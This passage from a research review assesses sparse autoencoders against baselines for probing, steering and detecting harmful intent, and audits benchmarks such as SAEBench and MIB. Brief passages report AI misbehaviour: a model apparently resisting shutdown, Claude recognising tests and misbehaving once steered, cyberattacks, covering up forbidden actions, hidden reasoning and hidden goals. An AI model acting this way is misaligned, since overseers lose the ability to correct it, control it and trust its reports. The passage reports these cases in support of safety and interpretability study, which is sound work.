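Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with probes that read a whole text. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. The Anthropic SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. When they copied the Anthropic method, their SAE probes had a 19.6% win rate against last-token baselines, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes.

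Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, by taking the highest value of each activation dimension. That works poorly, because a single dimension is unlikely to mean anything on its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns two vectors, q and v. If x_t is the activation vector at token t, the probe's score is

Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

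The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v turns the activations into a prediction. Comparison with this baseline cut the SAE win rate to 8.7%, with validation scores used to choose between whole-text and last-token versions of both the SAE method and the baseline.

The paper reports 60 datasets for this experiment, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives any of the three percentages. They match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so some datasets may have dropped out of the comparison. If the paper had printed the counts, readers could have seen this mismatch at once. They could also have seen how few datasets are behind the percentages, since the better baseline removed five wins.

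SAEs also found faults in two datasets, but they were not unique in this, since logistic regression could find both. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA, a grammar dataset, labels as correct. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a dataset for testing whether probes can tell AI-written text from human text, latents revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Subhash and Josh credit Neel Nanda, the study's senior author, with suggesting the check that showed logistic regression could also find spurious features.

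SAEs kept some advantages. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent gave the right answer more often than a 128-latent SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. The researchers also found this kind of investigation much easier with SAEs because tools for browsing latents already exist. The CoLA result would need a new test, since it comes from one dataset and they came across it while exploring.

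Other researchers have reported that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 SAE studies and caution against blaming every such disagreement on weak baselines. One of the positive studies compared its SAE classifiers only with last-token baselines, but it also examined pooling (combining information across tokens), so pooling alone can't explain why its results differ. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% shows that the baseline mattered within one study, but showing that it explains a difference between two studies would require using the same model, data, latents and classifier in both.

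### Why a perfect SAE might lose

A reader who commented on the retrospective imagined an ideal SAE that finds every feature a model represents at a given layer, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for each latent. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out circuits, but the reader doubted it would pass this test. The model might not represent the relevant concept as a simple direction at the chosen layer, or at any layer. Or the concept might combine more small features than a probe limited to k latents can use. An ordinary probe could still do reasonably well in these cases by adding up many weak clues.

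One of the researchers replied that the results matter little to someone who only wants to use SAEs to discover unknown features. But the researcher had hoped SAEs would have wider uses, and wanted to see practical tasks that good circuit discovery makes possible.

The reader then returned to the issue of using one layer for all tasks, and proposed adding every method at several layers to the quiver. The researcher agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but would be surprised if it made a big difference.

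The objection is correct about what the test measures. When SAE probes lose to other methods at classification, that is evidence that they aren't useful for detecting a known concept, but much weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's own concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves call probing a proxy, and suggest testing probes on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. An experiment could also settle the complaint about layers by giving every method the same set of layers and choosing among them by validation score.

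### SAEBench's eight metrics

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight metrics because no single ideal measure of an SAE exists.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active |
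| Sparse probing | How well a probe on one or a few latents detects a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes specialised biology knowledge but spares other knowledge |
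| Spurious Correlation Removal | Whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one concept damages only the probe for that concept |

SAEBench scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs on eight metrics. Developers had mostly judged new designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents, but SAEBench showed that gains on this measure do not reliably carry over to other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a nested series of dictionaries from coarse to fine, reconstruct activations slightly less well than some other designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics at the usual numbers of active latents. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs they worsened feature absorption and lowered scores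 on Spurious Correlation Removal.

The original SAE design did worse than the others on five of the eight metrics, but it had the best overall score for probing with a single latent when it used more than 200 active latents. Someone promoting that design could have reported only this result. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across a range of 20 to 200 active latents, since many of the scores depend heavily on how many latents are active.

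They also choose not to combine the metrics into a single score. Users care about different properties, and the metrics have different scales and amounts of noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary. That is reasonable, but without a rule, someone presenting a new SAE can emphasise whichever metrics turned out well. Naming one metric beforehand as the main test of the claim, and still reporting the other seven, could prevent this.

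### Noise in the benchmark

Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, also audited it. He measured its reseed noise, which is how much an SAE's score changes when the same evaluation is rerun with a different random seed, and used it to calculate the smallest reliable score difference between two SAEs.

If one score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. Chanin estimated σ from five runs and called the estimate s. Because five runs give only a rough estimate, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.776 (from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96:

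minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with a single latent, s was 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is 0.035. If two SAEs scored 0.72 and 0.75 in one run each, the difference would be too small to say confidently which was better.

Under Chanin's formula, the threshold falls from about 2.3s with three runs per SAE (0.020 in this example) to about 1.5s with five (0.013). The paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula and would lead readers to trust differences that are too small.

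A difference above the threshold doesn't establish that one SAE design is better, because the threshold accounts for noise in the evaluation but not for the additional noise from retraining an SAE with a new seed. In Chanin's comparison of four close variants of one design, only seven of the 34 metrics distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction.

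Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal have a more serious problem than noise, which is that their scores can fail to track how well an SAE has learned the true features. Chanin tested this on artificial activations with known features by comparing each score with how closely the SAE's dictionary matched those features. For Targeted Probe Perturbation with ten deleted latents, the rank correlation was −0.03. For a control group of features that the SAEs were too small to have learned, it was 0.42, although a sound metric should show no correlation there.

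Spurious Correlation Removal had a correlation of 0.65 when ten latents were deleted, but −0.64 when 500 were deleted. Even with ten deletions, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Both metrics are among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs scored best. Without them, the case for that design depends on feature absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. That case is weaker but still reasonable, because sparse probing tracked the true features fairly well and one of RAVEL's scores was among the least noisy in the audit. Chanin did not audit feature absorption.

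Automated interpretability had low reseed noise (standard deviation 0.004), but its scores depend on choices that a new seed doesn't change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together these caused more variation than the SAE's architecture for all four scoring methods and both models they tested. In one case, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%.

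Average scores stayed fairly stable in their experiments, but the lists of best-scoring latents often overlapped little more than expected by chance. The stable averages fit Chanin's low noise figure, which is for an average over 1,000 latents. Some of the differences between texts may be real, since a latent can be specific to one subject, but scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Authors therefore need to report how they produced these scores, and readers should be wary of comparing scores produced by different procedures. van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a minimum reporting checklist to help with this.

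### When to drop a metric

An author who reports every score in a faulty suite passes its noise on to readers. In SAEBench, the probing test on 113 datasets has a standard deviation of 0.002, and Targeted Probe Perturbation with 50 deleted latents has a standard deviation of 0.021. If the author averages the two scores, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.011, over five times that of the probing test. A real improvement of 0.01 in probing accuracy would exceed the probing test's minimum reliable difference of 0.008. But if the other metric shows no difference, the average improves by only 0.005, well below its minimum reliable difference of about 0.04.

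An author can legitimately drop a metric for a reason that would hold whatever the scores were, such as evidence that the metric does not measure what it should or a mismatch between the metric and the study. Chanin left SAEBench's unlearning and feature absorption metrics out of the audit because the first needs models trained to chat and the second diagnoses one specific fault. The author should make the decision before seeing any scores, drop the metric for every method and say so in the paper. An author who already knows the scores should publish them anyway and give the overall result with and without the metric. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the author would have kept the metric if the new method had done well on it.

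Dropping a bad metric can also let some failures go undetected. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE (its second layer), so that each latent contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The probing and automated interpretability scores barely moved, because they depend only on the first layer. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and the two metrics that Chanin advises against fell to about zero. An author who drops those two metrics should keep RAVEL or a reconstruction metric, because otherwise a badly broken SAE could get excellent scores.

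### A benchmark that fixes the tasks

Authors have less room to report selectively when someone else chooses the tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests methods that find circuits or locate concepts in activations. For circuits, it has four kinds of task: completing sentences with a name (such as the one about Mary and John), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The researchers chose the first two because they are well studied. They also chose two less-studied tasks because repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that work only on those tasks.

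The benchmark also fixes the models and the altered prompts that supply replacement signals. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, or scores from which the organisers can build them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion k of the connections, the two metrics are

performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk, model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

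with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A high performance ratio means that the circuits do the task well, and a low model distance means that they behave like the whole model. Authors can no longer choose a convenient circuit size, which was a major source of disagreement in Mahale's study.

The benchmark's results show why several models are necessary. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of replacing the signal on one connection at a time, had the best model distance, 0.02, on the field's favourite example, the names task in GPT-2 small. On the same task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, while the best method scored 0.01. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, it identified the right connections with an AUC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor results.

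The benchmark's public leaderboard shows a plain average and an average of transformed scores. The transformation, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), stops any one task from dominating the average, but it also changes how much each lead counts. On the performance ratio, one method led another by 1.13 on the names task in Gemma 2 2B and by 0.39 on multiple choice in Qwen. After the transformation, the leads are 0.073 and 0.078. Visitors can also filter the leaderboard by model or task, which updates the averages. This helps when a method is too slow to run on every model and task, but an author could search for the filter that puts their method first.

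### Gaps in the shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. Under the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the organisers would score every entry on a private test set, with at most two submissions a week. Entrants did not have to cover every model and task.

Four teams submitted ten methods to the shared task described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists results for five of the circuit methods on 11 combinations of model and task, but 34 of the 55 possible results for each metric are missing. The organisers could only suggest reasons, such as too little memory or limited access to hardware.

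Missing results can make an average misleading. One method averages the scores from three existing techniques. It has results for three combinations, with an average model distance of 0.037. Another method filters out connections with inconsistent effects. It has results for nine combinations, with an average of 0.080, so it looks more than twice as bad. But the two methods have identical averages on the three combinations that both teams attempted. The filtering method looks worse only because its team also tried harder combinations, including one on which it scored 0.45.

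Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly the best. The filtering method did especially well on model distance, and a different combination of existing techniques did best on the performance ratio. An author free to choose the metric could have declared either one the best.

The organisers also warn that a high score can come from the method instead of the model. One team used a flexible non-linear method to locate concepts. Such methods can find almost any concept, including ones the model doesn't use, and a private test set does not protect against this.

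How well hidden the test data are depends on the task.

| Task | Private test examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,000 | Names, objects and sentence templates that the public sets do not use |
| Arithmetic | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction | Pairs of one- and two-digit numbers in six published templates |
| Multiple choice | 50 | Questions generated from published lists of objects and colours |
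| ARC science questions | 1,188 easy, 586 hard | A dataset published in 2018 |
| RAVEL (concept track only) | None listed | A single test set of 1,000 |

Only the names task uses sentences that outsiders would struggle to reconstruct. Anyone can generate the arithmetic questions and could probably identify the private ARC questions by removing the public ones from the original dataset. There is no sign that any entrant did this.

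Repeated submissions are a more ordinary risk. Between the call in mid-May and the deadline on 1 August, a team could have submitted about 22 times and seen its private scores on the leaderboard. Keeping the best of that many attempts would inflate the score through luck alone, especially on a task with only 50 questions. The organisers could prevent this by scoring only each team's final entry, once, on another held-back test set.

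## Negative findings on sparse autoencoders and their effects

The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues was one of several between 2024 and 2026 in which SAEs did no better than simpler methods. In the others, researchers tried to use SAEs to separate related facts, remove dangerous knowledge, steer a model's answers and detect harmful requests.

### Editing and steering

In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAEs for GPT-2 small separate a city's country from its continent, so that a researcher can change one without changing the other. Farrell and colleagues tested whether suppressing SAE latents removes a model's knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. Neither team found an advantage over existing methods. The unlearning test later became one of SAEBench's eight metrics.

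*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on detecting concepts and on steering. Steering means pushing a model's output towards a concept, for example making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the user asks. To steer with an SAE, the researcher finds the latent for that concept and raises its value while the model writes. Other steering methods included fine-tuning the model and telling it in the prompt to mention the bridge.

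The benchmark covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each task. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing it. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

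score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model talk about the bridge while ignoring the question.

Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detectors was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, which did well at both tasks but was worse than prompting at steering.

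AxBench took its concepts from automatically written labels for SAE latents. A wrong label can make SAEs look worse than they are, because it leads the researcher to steer with the wrong latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix this by matching latents with the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in most posts with a given tag and few posts without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

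With these latents, steering came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. It still scored lower than prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen tested on the same concepts. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable for judging whether latents control the output, but it doesn't help someone choosing a method.

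The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen picked the concepts for which they had found good latents, whereas the LoRA score comes from the concepts that AxBench sampled. Running LoRA on the selected concepts would be fairer. Jørgensen and Hansen did guard against overfitting by tuning without one of their two layers and four of their 11 Stack Exchange forums. The study is therefore good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but not that SAEs beat strong baselines.

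### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published informal notes on an attempt to put SAEs to practical use. The team had invested heavily in SAEs but could not tell how well they worked, because it had no ground truth to check them against. It reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible.

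The researchers wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

The important test used out-of-distribution data, which is data unlike the training set. A probe can learn the true signal, which holds everywhere, or a spurious correlation, which holds only in data like the training set. The team expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent. A probe limited to a few latents would then be less likely to learn spurious correlations than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

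For training, the researchers combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. The researchers reserved some stronger jailbreaks for this set to make it harder. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

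The dense probe, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and just over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Probes on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data, although the best one came close to the dense probe in some out-of-distribution tests.

The team also tried probes on 2 to 50 latents. These probes did almost perfectly on data like the training set but distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results. The post is inconsistent about how many latents were necessary. According to its summary, the probes needed about 20 to fit the training data, but according to the detailed results, five or more closed most of the gap.

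The baseline was so good that an SAE probe could match it but not beat it by a useful margin. The experiment was a fair test of the team's prediction that SAE probes would hold up better on new data, but it can't show how they would compare on a task where dense probes perform poorly.

The researchers suspected that their SAEs did poorly because they had been trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary text instead of conversations. They tried training new SAEs on conversations and fine-tuning the old ones on the same kind of data. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Replacing some latents during fine-tuning, or adding the probe's own training prompts, made no significant difference. The researchers did this extra work after seeing disappointing results, but it could only help SAEs, so it makes the negative finding more convincing.

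Another experiment showed that the SAEs lost relevant information. The researchers compared a dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction (x̂) with one trained on the original activations (x). The probe on the reconstruction can draw on every latent, so having too few latents to choose from can't explain a lower score.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on similar test data | Loss on out-of-distribution data |
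|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on out-of-distribution data as on in-distribution test data. Someone who tested only on in-distribution data would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything that mattered.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They found other differences in formatting and removed them before running the main comparison.

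Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults using logistic regression. Because the fault is in the data, researchers can also use an SAE for one model to check data intended for another.

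### Why the SAE probes lost

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so a probe using only a few latents would do badly even with a perfect SAE. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly or missed some, which better training might fix. The dictionary may also contain spurious patterns as well as true ones, so that a small probe is no more likely to choose the right latents. After the experiment, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data.

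A commenter on the post argued that the model might have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical to it. An SAE that found this concept would be working correctly, yet it would perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether latents match the model's own concepts, though a linear probe trained on refusals might still outperform the SAE.

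### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being. They found their own probing results disheartening but not sufficient reason to change direction, so they also considered other negative findings on probing, unlearning and steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

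They argue that one failure is weak evidence against SAEs, because nobody knows which tasks suit them. But they also argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat good baselines should be easier to find. This argument is strong because researchers usually prefer to publish successes, so a shortage of published successes is stronger evidence than a shortage of published failures would be. The team knew of a few successes with clear comparisons to baselines, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code, but considered most of them niche or contrived.

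The team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not conclude that everyone should stop working on them. It did speculate that the field had invested too much in them. For those who continue, it recommended studying why SAEs fail on practical tasks instead of pursuing slightly better reconstruction. It was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which came from an attempt to fix a known fault.

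### Good scores without good latents

The same post describes a problem with automated interpretability scores, which researchers usually average over all latents, including those that are rarely active. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction, while thousands of others each detect one particular pair of words. Almost every latent would be easy to label, so the average score would be excellent. Weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active would reveal the problem.

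The choice of average affected the result of one of the team's own experiments. They had changed the training of one SAE design to discourage latents that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. Versions of this design did slightly worse than two rival designs in the unweighted average, and no clear pattern emerged, but the change generally improved the design's scores in the weighted average. The team published both averages and said they were unsure the change was an improvement, partly because training might just split one meaningless latent into several rarer ones.

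Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE must learn true features to score well. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8).

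When every feature was equally common, the TopK design, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200), even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%. They found almost only the most common ones.

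These percentages count every feature equally. In the realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Under the formula Korznikov and colleagues used to set these frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The SAEs therefore missed far less of what is active in a typical sample than the percentages suggest. But someone looking for signs of deception may well care about rare features.

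For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines trained with some parts held at random values. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed random. In the second, they could move a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder (the first layer) had random directions, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

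| Metric | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their experiment doesn't establish the broader claim that trained SAEs are no better than random. An SAE with a random decoder still learns when each latent should be active, and Chanin found that the probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active. In the version that limits how far the decoder directions can move, each direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees, so the decoder isn't fully random.

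Partly random SAEs are a useful null baseline for future studies. An author who reports that a new SAE scores 0.90 on interpretability should also report the score of a partly random one, since a baseline of 0.87 would make the result much less impressive. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card, so most groups that train SAEs could run this comparison.

### Known and unknown concepts

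Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative findings all involve concepts the researcher specified in advance. Someone detecting basketball players, steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge or removing biosecurity knowledge already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts that nobody specified.

One of their examples is finding out what makes people click on news headlines. The researcher trains an SAE on representations of the headlines, finds latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe what the texts that activate each latent have in common. This gives the researcher candidate explanations to test, such as surprise. Another example is tracing which concepts a model uses when it adds numbers or plans the next line of a poem.

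They also explain why SAEs should do worse than probes and prompting when the concept is already known. An ordinary logistic regression probe still has the information that an SAE's reconstruction loses, and developers have already trained the model to follow prompts. But neither method produces a list of concepts that nobody had thought of.

The distinction fits most of the evidence, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and Movva led the headline study that they use as a main example. A better test would be to predict, before anyone tries them, the new tasks on which SAEs will outperform other methods.

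SAEs have also had some success with known concepts. Peng and colleagues mention promising results and think better methods could make SAEs more competitive. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in English.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the March 2025 post with its authors, described a case that the distinction doesn't cover well, in which a researcher knows which concept is causing trouble but has no data that isolate it. Marks and colleagues had worked with a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, trained on data in which profession correlated with gender. They used SAE latents to remove the classifier's reliance on gender without any examples that separated the two. Marks concedes that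 a simple method based on deleting words also works well on this task, so the task was easier than expected. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, because researchers could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

SAEs should be compared with baselines for discovery as much as for detection. One participant in the same discussion agreed that SAEs could be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether they were better at this than other methods, especially those that don't require access to a model's activations or expensive training.

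Google DeepMind's team later encountered a similar case when its Gemini model appeared to resist being shut down. The model's written reasoning showed confusion about whether to finish a maths task or allow the shutdown. After the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there because this simple method had revealed an unexpected cause without an SAE.

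Researchers have still made discoveries with SAEs. Google DeepMind's examples include evidence that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and the extraction of a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Google DeepMind cautions that in the hidden-goal case, the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search.

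### Changes in laboratory priorities

Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. By then, its interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on today's models that tracks progress on that problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

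The team says it made the change partly because models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and recognising when they are being tested. Ambitious interpretability had also progressed less than the team had hoped, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments.

The team's main example of how it went wrong is its work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for anyone who wanted to use an SAE. The team says it learned far more from practical tasks and would have struggled to reach its conclusion about SAEs without them. Nanda gives a similar account in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* and says the team learned little in the first half of 2024.

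The post also describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

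The team gave the negative findings on SAEs as one of its reasons for changing direction. It is harder to judge how much they mattered compared with the arrival of more interesting models, because the fullest account is a post the team wrote afterwards to persuade other researchers to do the same. In the post, the team denies that it was under pressure to prove itself useful to Google.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

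Much of Lindsey's argument concerns what safety work now requires. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude and other models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain.

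SAEs are meant to break activations down into interpretable components, so their poor record may have contributed to Anthropic's decision. This is an inference from the timing and subject matter, and the needs Lindsey describes could have led to the same decision even if SAEs had done better.

Some of the effort has moved to tools that describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni (who also co-led the SAE probing study) and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool also did better than the baselines on a benchmark that involves investigating a deliberately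 misaligned model.

Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true, so they could share a weakness of SAEs, which can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text for some of its monitoring, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

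The original reason for building SAEs is also in dispute. Researchers built them because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important finding but thinks some of the excitement was overdone. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to find many of the concepts they wanted from SAEs by studying neurons directly.

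Work on SAEs has continued. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included preliminary work by Anthropic fellows on SAEs that average activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

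## Where negative interpretability results can be published

Smith and colleagues posted their negative findings on SAE probes to a forum because they did not think the work would make a good paper. Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs through ordinary review at ICML 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2026, NeurIPS added a category for negative results to its main programme. The choice of outlet is mostly a trade-off between faster publication and more thorough checking, with workshops falling between forums and conferences. Outlets also differ in how much explanation they expect for a failure.

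### Research blogs and forum posts

Anthropic's interpretability team reports unfinished work in its Circuits Updates. These were monthly when Google DeepMind's team borrowed the idea in 2024. DeepMind's first progress update was a collection of short items that did not meet the team's standard for a paper. Some were first steps in larger projects, and others were replications or negative results.

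One item tested Anthropic's advice. SAEs often end up with dead latents, which never become active. Researchers commonly reset these latents during training, a method called resampling. In January 2024, Anthropic had suggested adding a training term called "ghost grads" instead. DeepMind's team tried it and found it did worse than resampling. Multiplying the term by the proportion of dead latents made it competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. The team also tried some of Anthropic's February suggestions and adopted only one, a setting of the training algorithm that sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference.

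Few conferences would accept a paper on this, but any team training SAEs that spring could use it. In the same update, the team described an unsuccessful attempt to test SAEs on networks compiled from known programs and then compressed. It ran into several difficulties and came to suspect that such networks are very hard to compress without changing the programs they run.

DeepMind's team stated its confidence in each result where it could. It expected to be wrong about some of them, and asked readers to treat the update like an idea a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Authors rarely make such admissions in a conference paper, where they have to persuade reviewers. But readers have to work out for themselves which results are wrong, because nobody outside the team had to check them before publication.

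Careful researchers can also publish misleading posts. Subhash and Josh posted early results on SAE probing a few months before their paper with Kantamneni and colleagues, and described the paper's results as "substantially more negative". Anyone who read only the first post would have overestimated SAE probes. The researchers corrected this through their own further experiments, so the main problem was probably that they posted too soon, which a reviewer might not have caught.

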